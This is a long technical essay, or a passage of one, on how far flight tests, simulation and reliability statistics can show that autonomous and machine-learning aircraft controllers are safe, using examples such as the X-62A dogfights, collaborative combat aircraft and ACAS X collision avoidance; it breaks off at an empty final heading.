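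Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the speed as Mach 2. Kohler's figure is probably the closing speed of two jets each flying at about 600 miles per hour, since Mach 2 is roughly an F-16's top speed and far too fast for a dogfight.

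At that closing speed, the jets cover a mile in three seconds, so a safety pilot who needed three seconds to take over would have to start a mile away. Shield AI says the crews had to stop a fight if an aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another. Two jets heading straight at each other would cover 1,000 feet in less than six-tenths of a second, so this rule could not have prevented a head-on collision by itself. The X-62A's trips would not necessarily react to another aircraft either. The team probably relied mostly on how it set up each pass, the human opponent's ability to turn away, and what it had learned from the easier runs.

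During the dogfights, the safety pilots never used the switch that disconnects the controller, according to Kohler. Hefron said that pilots had not needed to take control in the run-up either. Neither account covers how often the automatic trips disconnected a controller, and those disconnections would not count as pilot interventions.

These flights are good evidence that learned controllers can fly near a crewed fighter, within set limits, without an accident. This was an achievement because dogfights are dangerous even between human pilots. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, cited dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades. But because the limits were in place throughout, the flights are not evidence that the controllers would have been safe without those limits.

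The public also knows little about how well the controllers fought. Hefron declined to give the results, citing classification, and nobody can infer them from simulator win rates. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A during another mock dogfight in May 2024. Fortune (2024) describes the trip as partly a public statement of confidence, but the ride adds very little evidence about the software.

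### What a software change undoes

The ACE team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, according to Kohler, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight on average. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the 21 flights came before the dogfights, so the total number of flights may be higher. The line count is a rough measure of how much the controllers changed, because engineers may have rewritten the same lines several times and retraining can alter every weight in a network without changing any code.

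An official quoted by AFRL says the safety trips let the team update a controller and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. Valpiani makes a similar argument in Prince's *The AI Test Force*, saying the X-62A can test very immature software without really putting the crew at risk. This is convincing for flights against simulated opponents, but less so for flights near a real F-16, where part of the team's confidence had to come from how earlier controllers had behaved.

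After a change, the team has to work out which of its results depended on the part that changed.

| What changed | Earlier results that probably still hold | What to fly again |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights, after retraining | How the aircraft responds to commands, and how the trips work | The controller's behaviour, from an easy test point up to the hardest one already flown |
| The whole controller | How the aircraft responds to commands, and how the trips work | The controller's behaviour, plus switching it on and off in flight |
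| The sensor that locates the other aircraft | How the aircraft responds to commands | Every manoeuvre that uses the other aircraft's position, starting with wide separation |
| A safety limit | The controller's behaviour far from that limit | The protection, with a controller that tries to break the new limit |
| The aircraft's weight or balance | The performance of its sensors and radio links | Take-off, landing and handling, starting with gentle manoeuvres |

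The easiest check is to feed recorded flight data to the old and new controllers and compare their commands. This finds obvious mistakes, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that recorded data cannot show how a controller's decisions affect what happens next. If the new controller turns half a second earlier, the recorded opponent will not respond. The team therefore also needs simulations in which the aircraft and its opponent react to each other.

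A reasonable flight retest starts with an easy point that every version has flown. If the result matches the prediction, the team repeats the hardest point the previous version passed before trying something harder. The retest should also include manoeuvres that the change was not supposed to affect. For example, when Fremont and colleagues retrained the taxiing network to handle a runway crossing, it got worse elsewhere on the runway.

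Repeating a test successfully once may not be enough, because Valpiani says a learned controller can do the same task twice with completely different outcomes. Hobbs and colleagues say a trained network usually gives the same output for the same input. Both can be right, because no two flights supply exactly the same inputs. A slightly different gust can lead to a slightly different turn, the opponent responds to that turn, and within seconds the two fights are very different.

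Counting the ACE flights as one controller's record would therefore be misleading. Together they are strong evidence that the X-62A is a safe aircraft for testing software that keeps changing, but much weaker evidence about the last version flown.

### Simulated missiles and a real sensor

In the Have Remy project in the autumn of 2025, Test Pilot School students flew controllers that Lockheed Martin had trained to evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, the company first trained dozens of controllers in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions. The best went on to more detailed simulations. In the last of these, students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to fly. At least five controllers reached the final stage of about six live flights.

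The missile existed only in software. A run ended when the aircraft evaded the missile, the missile hit, or the controller exceeded the safety parameters, and the crew then took over. The magazine does not report how many runs ended for each reason. The total number of takeovers would not show how many runs failed, because the crew also took over after successful runs.

To turn left on one run, the controller banked right and pushed the nose away, lifting the crew out of their seats. A pilot would call that a surprise, but for a build-up, it matters whether the same controller had done this in the simulator from the same starting point. If it had, the manoeuvre was strange but predicted; otherwise, the team had a reason to stop, even if the missile missed.

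Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports a successful evasion. The participants who spoke to Aerospace America put less weight on evasion, which was impossible in some scenarios. They wanted to know whether controllers trained in simple simulations would behave as expected in a real jet, and they agreed that the controllers did. Their conclusion seems better supported, since whether a simulated missile hits depends on the accuracy of the missile model.

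Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and says engineers could test software updates in hours before sending them to the aircraft. According to The Aviationist (2026), it is unclear whether the project repeatedly changed and reflew its controllers or moved them from simulation to flight only once. Five unchanged controllers sharing 100 test points equally would have flown about 20 each, and each version would have flown fewer if engineers changed the controllers along the way.

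Two more projects followed in April 2026. In HAVE HEAT, an infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a real T-38 jet and passed the data to a learned controller, which flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin (2026). Calculating a success rate from the 27 intercepts would require the number of attempts. The real sensor removed one of the main simplifications of the earlier tests. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes the parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, which put another company's controller on the aircraft and tested improved rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user.

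By July 2026, learned controllers were also flying F-16s more ordinary than the X-62A at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. DARPA (2026) says a new kit connects the controller to the jet without changing the jet's core software, and a pilot on board can switch it off. Because the core software is unchanged, years of evidence about it still apply. The team still has to test the kit, including whether the switch works during a violent manoeuvre.

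### Combat aircraft with no cockpit

The Air Force wants uncrewed jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its crewed fighters. These jets have no cockpit, so they cannot carry a safety pilot. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. Losey (2025), in *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*, reports that Anduril emphasised the aircraft's semi-autonomous control from the first flight.

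On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from a company-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was injured, but the aircraft was a total loss. A report in AIAA's *GA-ASI YFQ-42A CCA Prototype Crashes During California Test Flight* (2026) describes the crash as the programme's first known flight mishap. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes it to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

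The company does not explain how the miscalculation led to the crash, but either error can be dangerous. An aircraft's stall speed rises with the square root of its weight, so if the aircraft is 10 percent heavier than its autopilot calculates, it will stall at a speed about 5 percent higher than calculated. If its centre of gravity is further back than calculated, it will respond more sharply to pitch commands, and the autopilot may overcorrect. Just after take-off, the aircraft has little height in which to recover.

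Nothing in General Atomics' account suggests that a learned controller was at fault. The crash shows that a programme preparing for air combat can lose an aircraft to an error in a much more basic calculation. Almost eight months of successful take-offs had not ruled out the fault, possibly because they all took place at weights and balances that the software handled correctly.

General Atomics changed the software, and the YFQ-42A was flying again by 21 May after a joint review with the Air Force. The company says technical authorities endorsed the change but does not list the test points it repeated. A cautious retest would first reproduce the crash conditions in simulation, then include take-offs at several weights and balances.

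The Air Force awarded both companies production contracts in June. In July, the YFQ-44A fired an inert missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, in the Air Force's first live-fire test of such an aircraft. Before the launch, the aircraft carried inert missiles without releasing them so that engineers could check its handling, and later tests checked the data link between the aircraft and the weapon, according to Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*. A human operator still makes every decision to release a weapon, so a successful shot does not show that the software can choose when to fire. The YFQ-42A has since launched a missile of the same type from its internal bay, according to Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

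These aircraft can also change controllers quickly. Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* reports that the YFQ-44A switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's during a single flight. A good result with the first controller would not show that the second was safe.

Crewed aircraft are now joining these tests. *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A was flying with Air Force fighters by September 2026. In October, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions in flight, and its software worked out the manoeuvres, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Such instructions make a build-up harder to judge because an aircraft can carry them out in several acceptable ways, so the team can no longer compare the flight with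 a single predicted path and a tolerance around it. The team has to decide before the flight which manoeuvres it would accept, and treat any other as a reason to stop, even if the aircraft completes the task.

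## How much safety a clean test record can demonstrate

A successful build-up produces many completed tests and no accidents. On its own, this record supports only a weak claim about how often the aircraft would fail in service. Other evidence can strengthen the claim, but each piece adds an assumption that the flights don't test.

### The limit from failure-free testing

Suppose an aircraft fails at a constant average rate of *λ* times per hour, and one failure does not make another more likely. The chance of flying *n* hours without a failure is then *e*^(−*λn*).

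Even a bad aircraft can have a run of luck, so statisticians look for the failure rate at which a clean record would be a 5 percent fluke. Setting *e*^(−*λn*) = 0.05 gives

*λ* = 2.996 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After 300 hours without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is one failure per 100 hours. Lowering that limit to one per billion hours, the usual target for catastrophic failures, would take about three billion clean hours. A single aircraft flying day and night would need 342,000 years to fly them, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. Joby's 800 automated hours, if none of them included a catastrophic failure, give a limit of one per 267 hours.

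The true failure rate may be far below the limit. An excellent aircraft would probably complete 800 hours without a failure, but so would one that fails once every 5,000 hours on average. The 95 percent confidence level means that an aircraft with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of producing this clean record. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the aircraft's failure rate is below the limit.

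One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so a team that had planned for three billion hours would need 4.7 billion. The calculation also assumes that the aircraft and its surroundings stay the same. If engineers retrain the controller halfway through, the count, strictly speaking, starts again.

### Two papers from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 examined whether anything could shorten the test times needed to demonstrate safety. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, the first failure would take over a million years on average with one unit running, and 114 years with ten thousand running at once.

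Speeding up the test helps only if the system normally waits a long time between inputs. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and real-time systems tend to use most of their computing power already.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

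Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found that reliability growth slowed in the same way in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up early. Those that remain are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

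Their best-known result concerns an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50 percent chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and only a 10 percent chance of another 9,000. To show a 50 percent chance of a billion more failure-free hours, an observer must first record a billion of them.

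A good development method helps less than one might hope. If a method has produced *n* successful systems and no failures, the same kind of reasoning gives the next system a success probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target.

The target of one failure per billion hours is reasonable, and Littlewood and Strigini didn't reject it. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of suffering such a failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But testing can't show that an aircraft meets the target.

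### What earlier evidence can add

The arithmetic of 1993 still holds, so the replies to it concern what else may count as evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that they never set a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Cheaper computers have since made very long simulated tests possible, but these raise doubts about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each run has passed.

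A team knows something about its aircraft before the first flight. It may have proved that a simple monitor is correct, or built similar systems before. Bayesian statistics expresses this knowledge as a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate is before testing, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior. An engineer may be able to defend "90 percent confident that the rate is below this target", but not a probability for every possible rate, and when the tests produce no failures, those probabilities can determine the answer.

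*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference as updating every prior distribution that fits the available evidence and reporting the worst result. The assessor therefore does not have to choose a single prior.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this method to self-driving cars. Let *p* be the failure rate the developers want to rule out, *ε* the lower rate they designed for, and *θ* their confidence before testing that they achieved *ε*. With no failures, the worst case is that a good car only just meets *ε*, and a bad one is only just worse than *p*, where it is hardest to detect. For 95 percent confidence, the odds in favour of the good car have to reach 19 to 1, which takes approximately

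*n* = ln[19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*] / (*p* − *ε*)

failure-free miles. Zhao and colleagues set *p* at the US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and *ε* at a hundredth of that. The 3/*n* rule requires 275 million miles without a death. A developer who starts out 90 percent confident needs only 69 million, while one who starts out 10 percent confident needs 476 million. By the same formula, starting at 50 percent requires 273 million, so the ordinary rule is roughly what a developer with an open mind would need.

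For an aircraft, the reduction in flight hours isn't nearly enough. With *p* at one failure per billion hours, *ε* a hundred times lower and 90 percent prior confidence, the formula still requires about 755 million hours. At 95 percent it requires none, but then the claim rests entirely on how the team arrived at 95 percent. The method is valuable mainly because it shows how much the claim depends on prior confidence.

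It also shows that a single death can quickly erase confidence. The developer with 90 percent prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death. That is over three times as many miles as a standard Bayesian calculation requires if it starts with every rate equally likely.

A software update can also require extensive new testing. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the developer is 99 percent certain, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80 percent it needs about 170 million. The 170 million miles exceed what the old version needed because the developer's strong confidence in the original design only partly carries over to the new one. A test programme that changes its controller between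 flights has the same problem and far fewer flight hours.

### Thirty-two encounters

The helicopter tests of ACAS Xr over Long Island Sound produced 32 completed encounters and no near mid-air collisions. For a count of encounters, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^32, where *p* is the chance of a near mid-air collision in each. Setting this to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) = 0.089, or 8.9 percent per encounter.

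The shortcut 3/*n* gives 9.4 percent, which is close enough for most purposes. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take 299 clean encounters, and 0.1 percent would take 2,995.

The team had scripted every path to miss, so the encounters weren't a random sample of those that helicopters meet in service. Even the 8.9 percent limit requires such a sample, so the flights can't establish any upper limit on the collision rate in service.

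### Weighting each situation by how often it occurs

High-risk tests are a poor sample of ordinary flying by design. They can still contribute to an estimate of risk if the team treats each kind of situation separately. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the total as a sum over all situations:

total risk = sum of (how often the situation occurs × how often the system fails in it).

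Here is an invented example for an automatic landing system.

| Situation | Share of landings | Failures in that situation | Failures per million landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approach | 98.99% | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |
| Strong, gusty crosswind | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.10 |
| Another aircraft crosses the approach | 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 1.00 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.11 |

A crossing aircraft appears in one landing in 10,000 but accounts for 90 percent of the risk. To support the figure of 1 failure in 100 crossings, the team needs about 300 crossings without a failure. The best statistical argument for constrained high-risk tests is that the team can stage that many in a few months, whereas it would need about three million landings to encounter them by chance.

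The staged crossings need a mix of speeds, angles and warning times similar to that of crossings in service. To get this mix, a team could draw its test cards at random from a description of real crossings instead of choosing them by hand. Limits on the test can still spoil the result, as the planned gaps did for the helicopters.

An error in the estimated frequency changes the calculated failure rate. If aircraft actually cross the approach once in 1,000 landings, the last row contributes 10 failures per million instead of 1, and the total rises from 1.11 to 10.11. The team could fly all 300 crossings perfectly without discovering the error, because the tests measure only how often the system fails once a crossing has begun. The frequency can also change when an operator moves the aircraft to a busier airport.

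Ordinary approaches are harder to show safe by testing alone, since supporting the figure in the first row would take 300 million landings. After 500 landings without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 0.6 percent, or about 6,000 failures per million landings, which is far larger than everything else in the table. High-risk tests reduce the uncertainty about the situations they cover, but not about the rest of the total, including any situation that nobody thought to list.

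A system that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-source driving systems and found this inconsistency in most of them. A system could handle a critical situation and then fail a milder version of it because it had chosen a different manoeuvre. The tests used simulated cars, but an aircraft controller that chooses between manoeuvres could have the same weakness. Li and colleagues also warn against failing a system when no vehicle with the same brakes and steering could have escaped the situation.

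The weighting matters for repairs as well. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Fixing one fault found in ordinary flying may therefore improve safety far more than fixing ten such rare faults found by a search. Zhao and colleagues show that neither approach is always better. If a team divides its tests equally among ten kinds of situation and the only fault lies in one of them, the planned tests are more likely than random sampling to find it when that situation makes up much less than a tenth of real operation, and less likely when it makes up much more.

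### Encounter models and the risk ratio

For collision avoidance, the frequencies come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft come close to each other. Developers usually build it by fitting a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables, to radar recordings. A program might draw an altitude first, then a speed typical of that altitude, then a climb or turn rate that fits both. By repeating this, it can generate millions of encounters in roughly the proportions found in the recordings.

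Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, used a model based on nine months of US radar data to compare an early ACAS X with TCAS. The standard measure is

risk ratio = (probability of a near mid-air collision with the system) / (probability without it).

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference. Because both probabilities come from the same set of encounters, the ratio depends only on the mix of encounters, not on how many an aircraft has per year.

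| System | Caused by the system | Left unresolved | Total risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 1.62% | 1.90% | 3.60% |
| ACAS X | 0.81% | 0.67% | 1.48% |

For every 1,000 near mid-air collisions that would occur without a collision avoidance system, the total ratios imply 36 with TCAS and about 15 with ACAS X. (The published components of the TCAS ratio add up to slightly less than its total.) More than half of the ACAS X figure comes from encounters that would have ended safely without an alert. A flight test that includes only aircraft on dangerous courses would miss those encounters.

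The helicopter flights can't replace the simulations because they can't produce a meaningful risk ratio. With planned separation, the probability of a near mid-air collision is practically zero both with and without the system, so dividing one by the other doesn't measure how much the system reduces risk.

A published ratio is only as reliable as the models used to calculate it. Stroeve notes in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that the developers of ACAS Xu used encounter models of crewed aircraft because they had too little radar data on drones. A drone circling over one field all afternoon probably encounters other traffic differently from an aircraft travelling between airports.

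Stroeve also tested the common practice of simulating an encounter with perfect altimeters and adding the altimeter error to the final miss distance afterwards. This practice leaves out the effect that altimeter errors can have on the collision avoidance system's instructions. In one simulated encounter, ACAS Xa reversed its instruction in time and the aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart vertically. In another run with small sensor errors, it instructed the same descending pilot to descend faster, and the result was a near mid-air collision. When Stroeve included altimeter errors in the simulation from the start, the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision rose by as much as 63 percent for ACAS Xa, in encounters with horizontal turns, and by at most 8 percent for TCAS.

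The encounters in that study did not follow real frequencies, so the 63 percent figure cannot be used to correct the published ratios. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of tuning during the system's development, each evaluated in simulation. Stroeve suggests that tuning with the shortcut may have made ACAS Xa less robust to the errors the shortcut left out, and recommends that the final evaluation use sufficiently independent methods.

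In *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa*, van Beek (2021) ran each encounter 10,000 times with random variations. The result depended most on whether pilots responded to the first instruction, how long they took, and how far the altimeters were off. Pilot behavior usually mattered more than the sensors. For ACAS Xa, making any one of these factors twice as bad roughly doubled the probability of a near mid-air collision. If an analyst assumes a five-second response and real pilots take longer, the difference could easily cancel the calculated advantage of a better system.

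### Simulating the dangerous encounters more often

Ten thousand runs are enough when about one in a hundred ends badly. For rarer failures, analysts use importance sampling. If *f*(*x*) is the probability of encounter *x* in service and *g*(*x*) its probability in the simulation, each failure gets a weight of *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*), and the estimate from *N* runs is

failure rate ≈ (1/*N*) × sum of *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) over the runs that failed.

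Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is dangerous, the system fails in 10 percent of those, and it never fails in the others. The true failure rate is one in 100,000. Ordinary sampling with 10,000 runs would probably find no failures at all. If half the runs are dangerous encounters instead, about 500 will fail. Each dangerous encounter is now 5,000 times more common than in service, so each failure counts as 1/5,000, and

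(1/10,000) × 500 × (1/5,000) = 1/100,000.

The result has a typical error of about 4 percent. Ordinary sampling would need some 50 million runs to do as well.

The weights contain the same frequencies as the table of landings, so they have the same weakness. If dangerous encounters are ten times more common than assumed, the estimate is ten times too low, and running the simulation for longer only makes the wrong number look more precise. The method can also fail when the simulation rarely produces an important kind of encounter. Most runs then miss it, and a run that includes it receives an enormous weight.

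The analyst also has to know *g*(*x*), or at least a good approximation. A search that keeps changing its cases to provoke failures may not provide one.

### Checking a simulator against flights

All these estimates depend on a simulator that behaves like the real aircraft. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing failure rates in simulation and in the real world. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 situations on real roads, or 3.4 percent, and 45 in 2,000 simulated situations, or 2.25 percent. The testers want 95 percent confidence that the difference is below 2 percentage points.

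Although the measured difference of 1.15 points looks acceptable, it has a standard error of about 0.88 points from chance variation in the two samples. The calculated confidence is therefore only 83 percent, and the simulator fails. Doubling the simulated runs raises the confidence to 91 percent, which is still too low. The simulator passes only after engineers improve it and its near-miss rate rises to 2.9 percent.

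This works because near misses were common. When failures are rare, a small real sample usually contains none. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, there is a 72 percent chance that 32 real encounters will include no failures. A simulator that can't produce the failure would then match the flights exactly, even though its failure rate is wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that trust in a simulator also has to come from the quality of its physical models and the way its developers built it.

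Flights are better used to compare the aircraft with the simulator on things that happen every time, such as alert times, roll rates and position errors. Suppose alert times vary by about two seconds from run to run. Thirty-two flights then give the average to within about 0.7 seconds. That is enough to show convincingly that a simulator gives its alerts a second too early, even though so few flights reveal almost nothing about the collision rate. Engineers can then correct the simulator and rerun the millions of encounters.

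The validation covers only the conditions that the flights included. An average over 32 runs is little help in detecting rare, slow responses. If one response in a hundred takes far too long, there is only about a 28 percent chance that the sample contains one. A simulator's agreement with one sensor also does not mean it will match another, as the older transponder signals showed in the Reliable Robotics flights at Hollister. A simulator error that invents failures wastes the engineers' time, but one that hides failures can get somebody killed, so a test that treats both errors alike is too lenient.

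### What an intervention hides

Protected tests produce incomplete data because, after an intervention, no one can observe how the flight would otherwise have ended. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, make this point about a monitor in a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. To find out, analysts have to reconstruct how the drive would have gone without the braking, including what other drivers would have done, and the answer depends on the model they use.

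A team can calculate how much safety-pilot takeovers affect the upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a landing system makes 1,000 approaches and the safety pilot takes over in 20. If all 20 would have ended safely without the takeover, the record contains no failures and the upper limit is 0.3 percent per landing. If all 20 would have ended in a crash, the limit is about 2.9 percent, almost ten times higher. Replaying each takeover in a simulator can narrow this range, but only if the simulator is accurate that close to an accident.

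Counting every takeover as a failure can also mislead, even though it seems cautious. A pilot who has watched 900 good landings may wait longer before stepping in, so the number of takeovers can fall while the software stays the same. Zhao and colleagues, in the 2020 study of self-driving cars, argue that a falling trend in takeovers is useful for planning but should not be the basis of a safety claim.

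The details of each event are worth recording for the same reason. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a monitor that makes 50,000 decisions and four mistakes, two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four errors" would not show how many were missed dangers. They show that with such coarse data, even an analyst who tries to be conservative can make a dangerously optimistic claim.

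If the aircraft will keep its monitor in service, the test flights are direct evidence about the aircraft and monitor together, and the 3/*n* limit applies to that combination. The limit does not carry over to an aircraft that was tested with a safety pilot but will operate without one.

### Multiplying two failure rates

A controller and its monitor cannot be tested together for long enough to measure how often both fail. Their failure rates can be measured separately and multiplied, but only if their failures are independent. In that case, if each fails once in 1,000 encounters, both would fail together once in a million.

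Littlewood and Strigini explain why this often isn't so, even for two programs that share no parts and have different authors. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of encounters are hard, and the controller and the monitor each fail in 10 percent of those and never in the rest. Each then fails once in 1,000 encounters overall. But both fail together in

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

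or one encounter in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate the multiplication gave.

Developing programs separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe a study in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately developed versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 0.07 percent of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. These programs were much less reliable than flight software, so the study doesn't show how strongly the failures of two very reliable programs would depend on each other.

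Testing can't easily confirm the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a century of continuous testing would still have about a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure. Butler and Finelli also consider a system in which three versions vote, each running once a second and failing once in a million runs. The chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but without independence it could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

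The correct calculation replaces the monitor's overall failure rate with its rate in the cases where the controller has failed:

both fail = (controller fails) × (monitor fails, given that the controller has failed).

To show that the monitor misses fewer than 1 percent of the controller's failures, a team needs to observe about 300 of them, and the monitor must catch every one. If the controller fails once in 1,000 encounters, collecting that many failures takes about 300,000 encounters, which is feasible only in simulation. A deliberately bad controller can produce 300 failures in a few flights, but they are the failures its programmers thought of, and they may be easier for the monitor to catch than the real controller's failures.

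## Using test results to approve an aircraft for operation

Proofs, simulator runs, staged encounters and ordinary flights each support only part of what an applicant claims about an aircraft. Before an authority can approve the aircraft, the applicant has to combine this evidence, usually in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The authority then looks for gaps in the argument.

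The stated use matters a great deal because nobody can test whether an aircraft is "safe" in general. A team needs a specific claim that it can break down and test, such as that the aircraft avoids other aircraft below 10,000 feet, in daylight, within 30 miles of one airport.

### A safety case for avoiding other aircraft

Suppose a company wants to fly an uncrewed cargo aircraft and claims that the aircraft "avoids other aircraft in this airspace". This claim is true only if several smaller claims are true.

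| Smaller claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The real traffic resembles the traffic the engineers assumed | Analysis of radar recordings | A move to a busier airport |
| The aircraft detects other traffic in time | Safe scenarios, such as ordinary flights near busy airports | Traffic without a working transponder |
| The software chooses a manoeuvre that works | Simulation of many encounters, and proofs for simplified ones | Sensor errors missing from the simulator |
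| The real aircraft flies that manoeuvre as simulated | Constrained high-risk tests with a real intruder | Planned gaps too wide to trigger an alert |
| False data does not steer it into a collision | Constrained high-risk tests with deliberately wrong positions | A fault that nobody thought to stage |
| All of this stays true | Service experience | A software update |

Flights in 2025 with a prototype of ACAS Xr provide evidence for several of these rows. Sagetech Avionics' *Airborne Omni-Directional Surveillance*, a final report to the FAA, describes a TigerShark drone that flew 136 planned encounters with a Cessna 172 in New York State. In some of them, engineers shifted the position that the Cessna broadcast to test whether the system would detect the error. The system checks a broadcast position by interrogating the other aircraft's transponder, and should accept it only if the two agree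 to within 1,115 feet in range and 100 feet in altitude. In one run, it accepted a position with an error of 500 feet and rejected one with an error of 1,750 feet.

The check usually worked, but in several cases the system accepted positions outside the limits, and in others it rejected positions that engineers had not altered. It also sometimes kept using a broadcast that had failed the check. A safety case has to list these results as evidence against the claim about false data until someone explains them.

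The ordinary flights revealed a different kind of fault, a bottleneck that kept some broadcast positions from reaching the ACAS Xr processor. It appeared when a Piper Dakota carried the same equipment near Portland, Seattle and Los Angeles. Engineers made several fixes, but the problem came back on each flight as the traffic got denser. Staged encounters with one Cessna would not have exposed it, however many were flown. Sagetech reports that the bottleneck did not affect aircraft within the range ACAS Xr needs.

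Aircraft with older Mode C transponders were scarce even over Los Angeles. In one stretch of about 2,800 seconds, the Dakota collected only 322 seconds of relevant tracks from them. The industry standard requires at least 5,000 seconds, which would have taken about twelve hours at that rate. Sagetech wants the committee to reconsider the figure, which is understandable because few aircraft still rely on Mode C. But Mode C also produced the large position errors in the Reliable Robotics flights at Hollister, so a lower requirement would leave less evidence about a known weakness.

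All these flights used version 4 of ACAS Xr. Version 5 corrects some of the faults, including advisories that switched back and forth between intruders. Sagetech recommends flying the new version before anyone relies on the corrections.

### How a weak link becomes a restriction

A calculation can show which of the smaller claims matters most. Let *r* be the risk ratio when the aircraft has a good track of the intruder, and *d* the share of dangerous intruders it detects in time. If it does nothing about the rest, then

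overall risk ratio = *d* × *r* + (1 − *d*).

Suppose simulations give an *r* of 0.05, and the authority wants an overall ratio of at most 0.10. If the system detects 99 percent of intruders, the overall ratio is about 0.06, but at 90 percent it rises to 0.145 with the same avoidance software. To meet the limit, the system must detect at least 94.7 percent. By the failure-free bound, 56 detections in a row would support that figure, provided the intruders resemble local traffic. The 136 test encounters do not meet that condition because they all used the same Cessna.

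If 6 percent of the dangerous intruders carry no transponder and a company's aircraft has no other way to detect them, the aircraft fails the safety requirement before any flight tests. The company can add a radar or ask for approval only in airspace where every aircraft must carry a transponder. Test evidence often leads to limits of this kind. Where part of the safety argument is weak, the authority can limit the operation so that safety does not depend on that part.

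### What the FAA and EASA accept in late 2026

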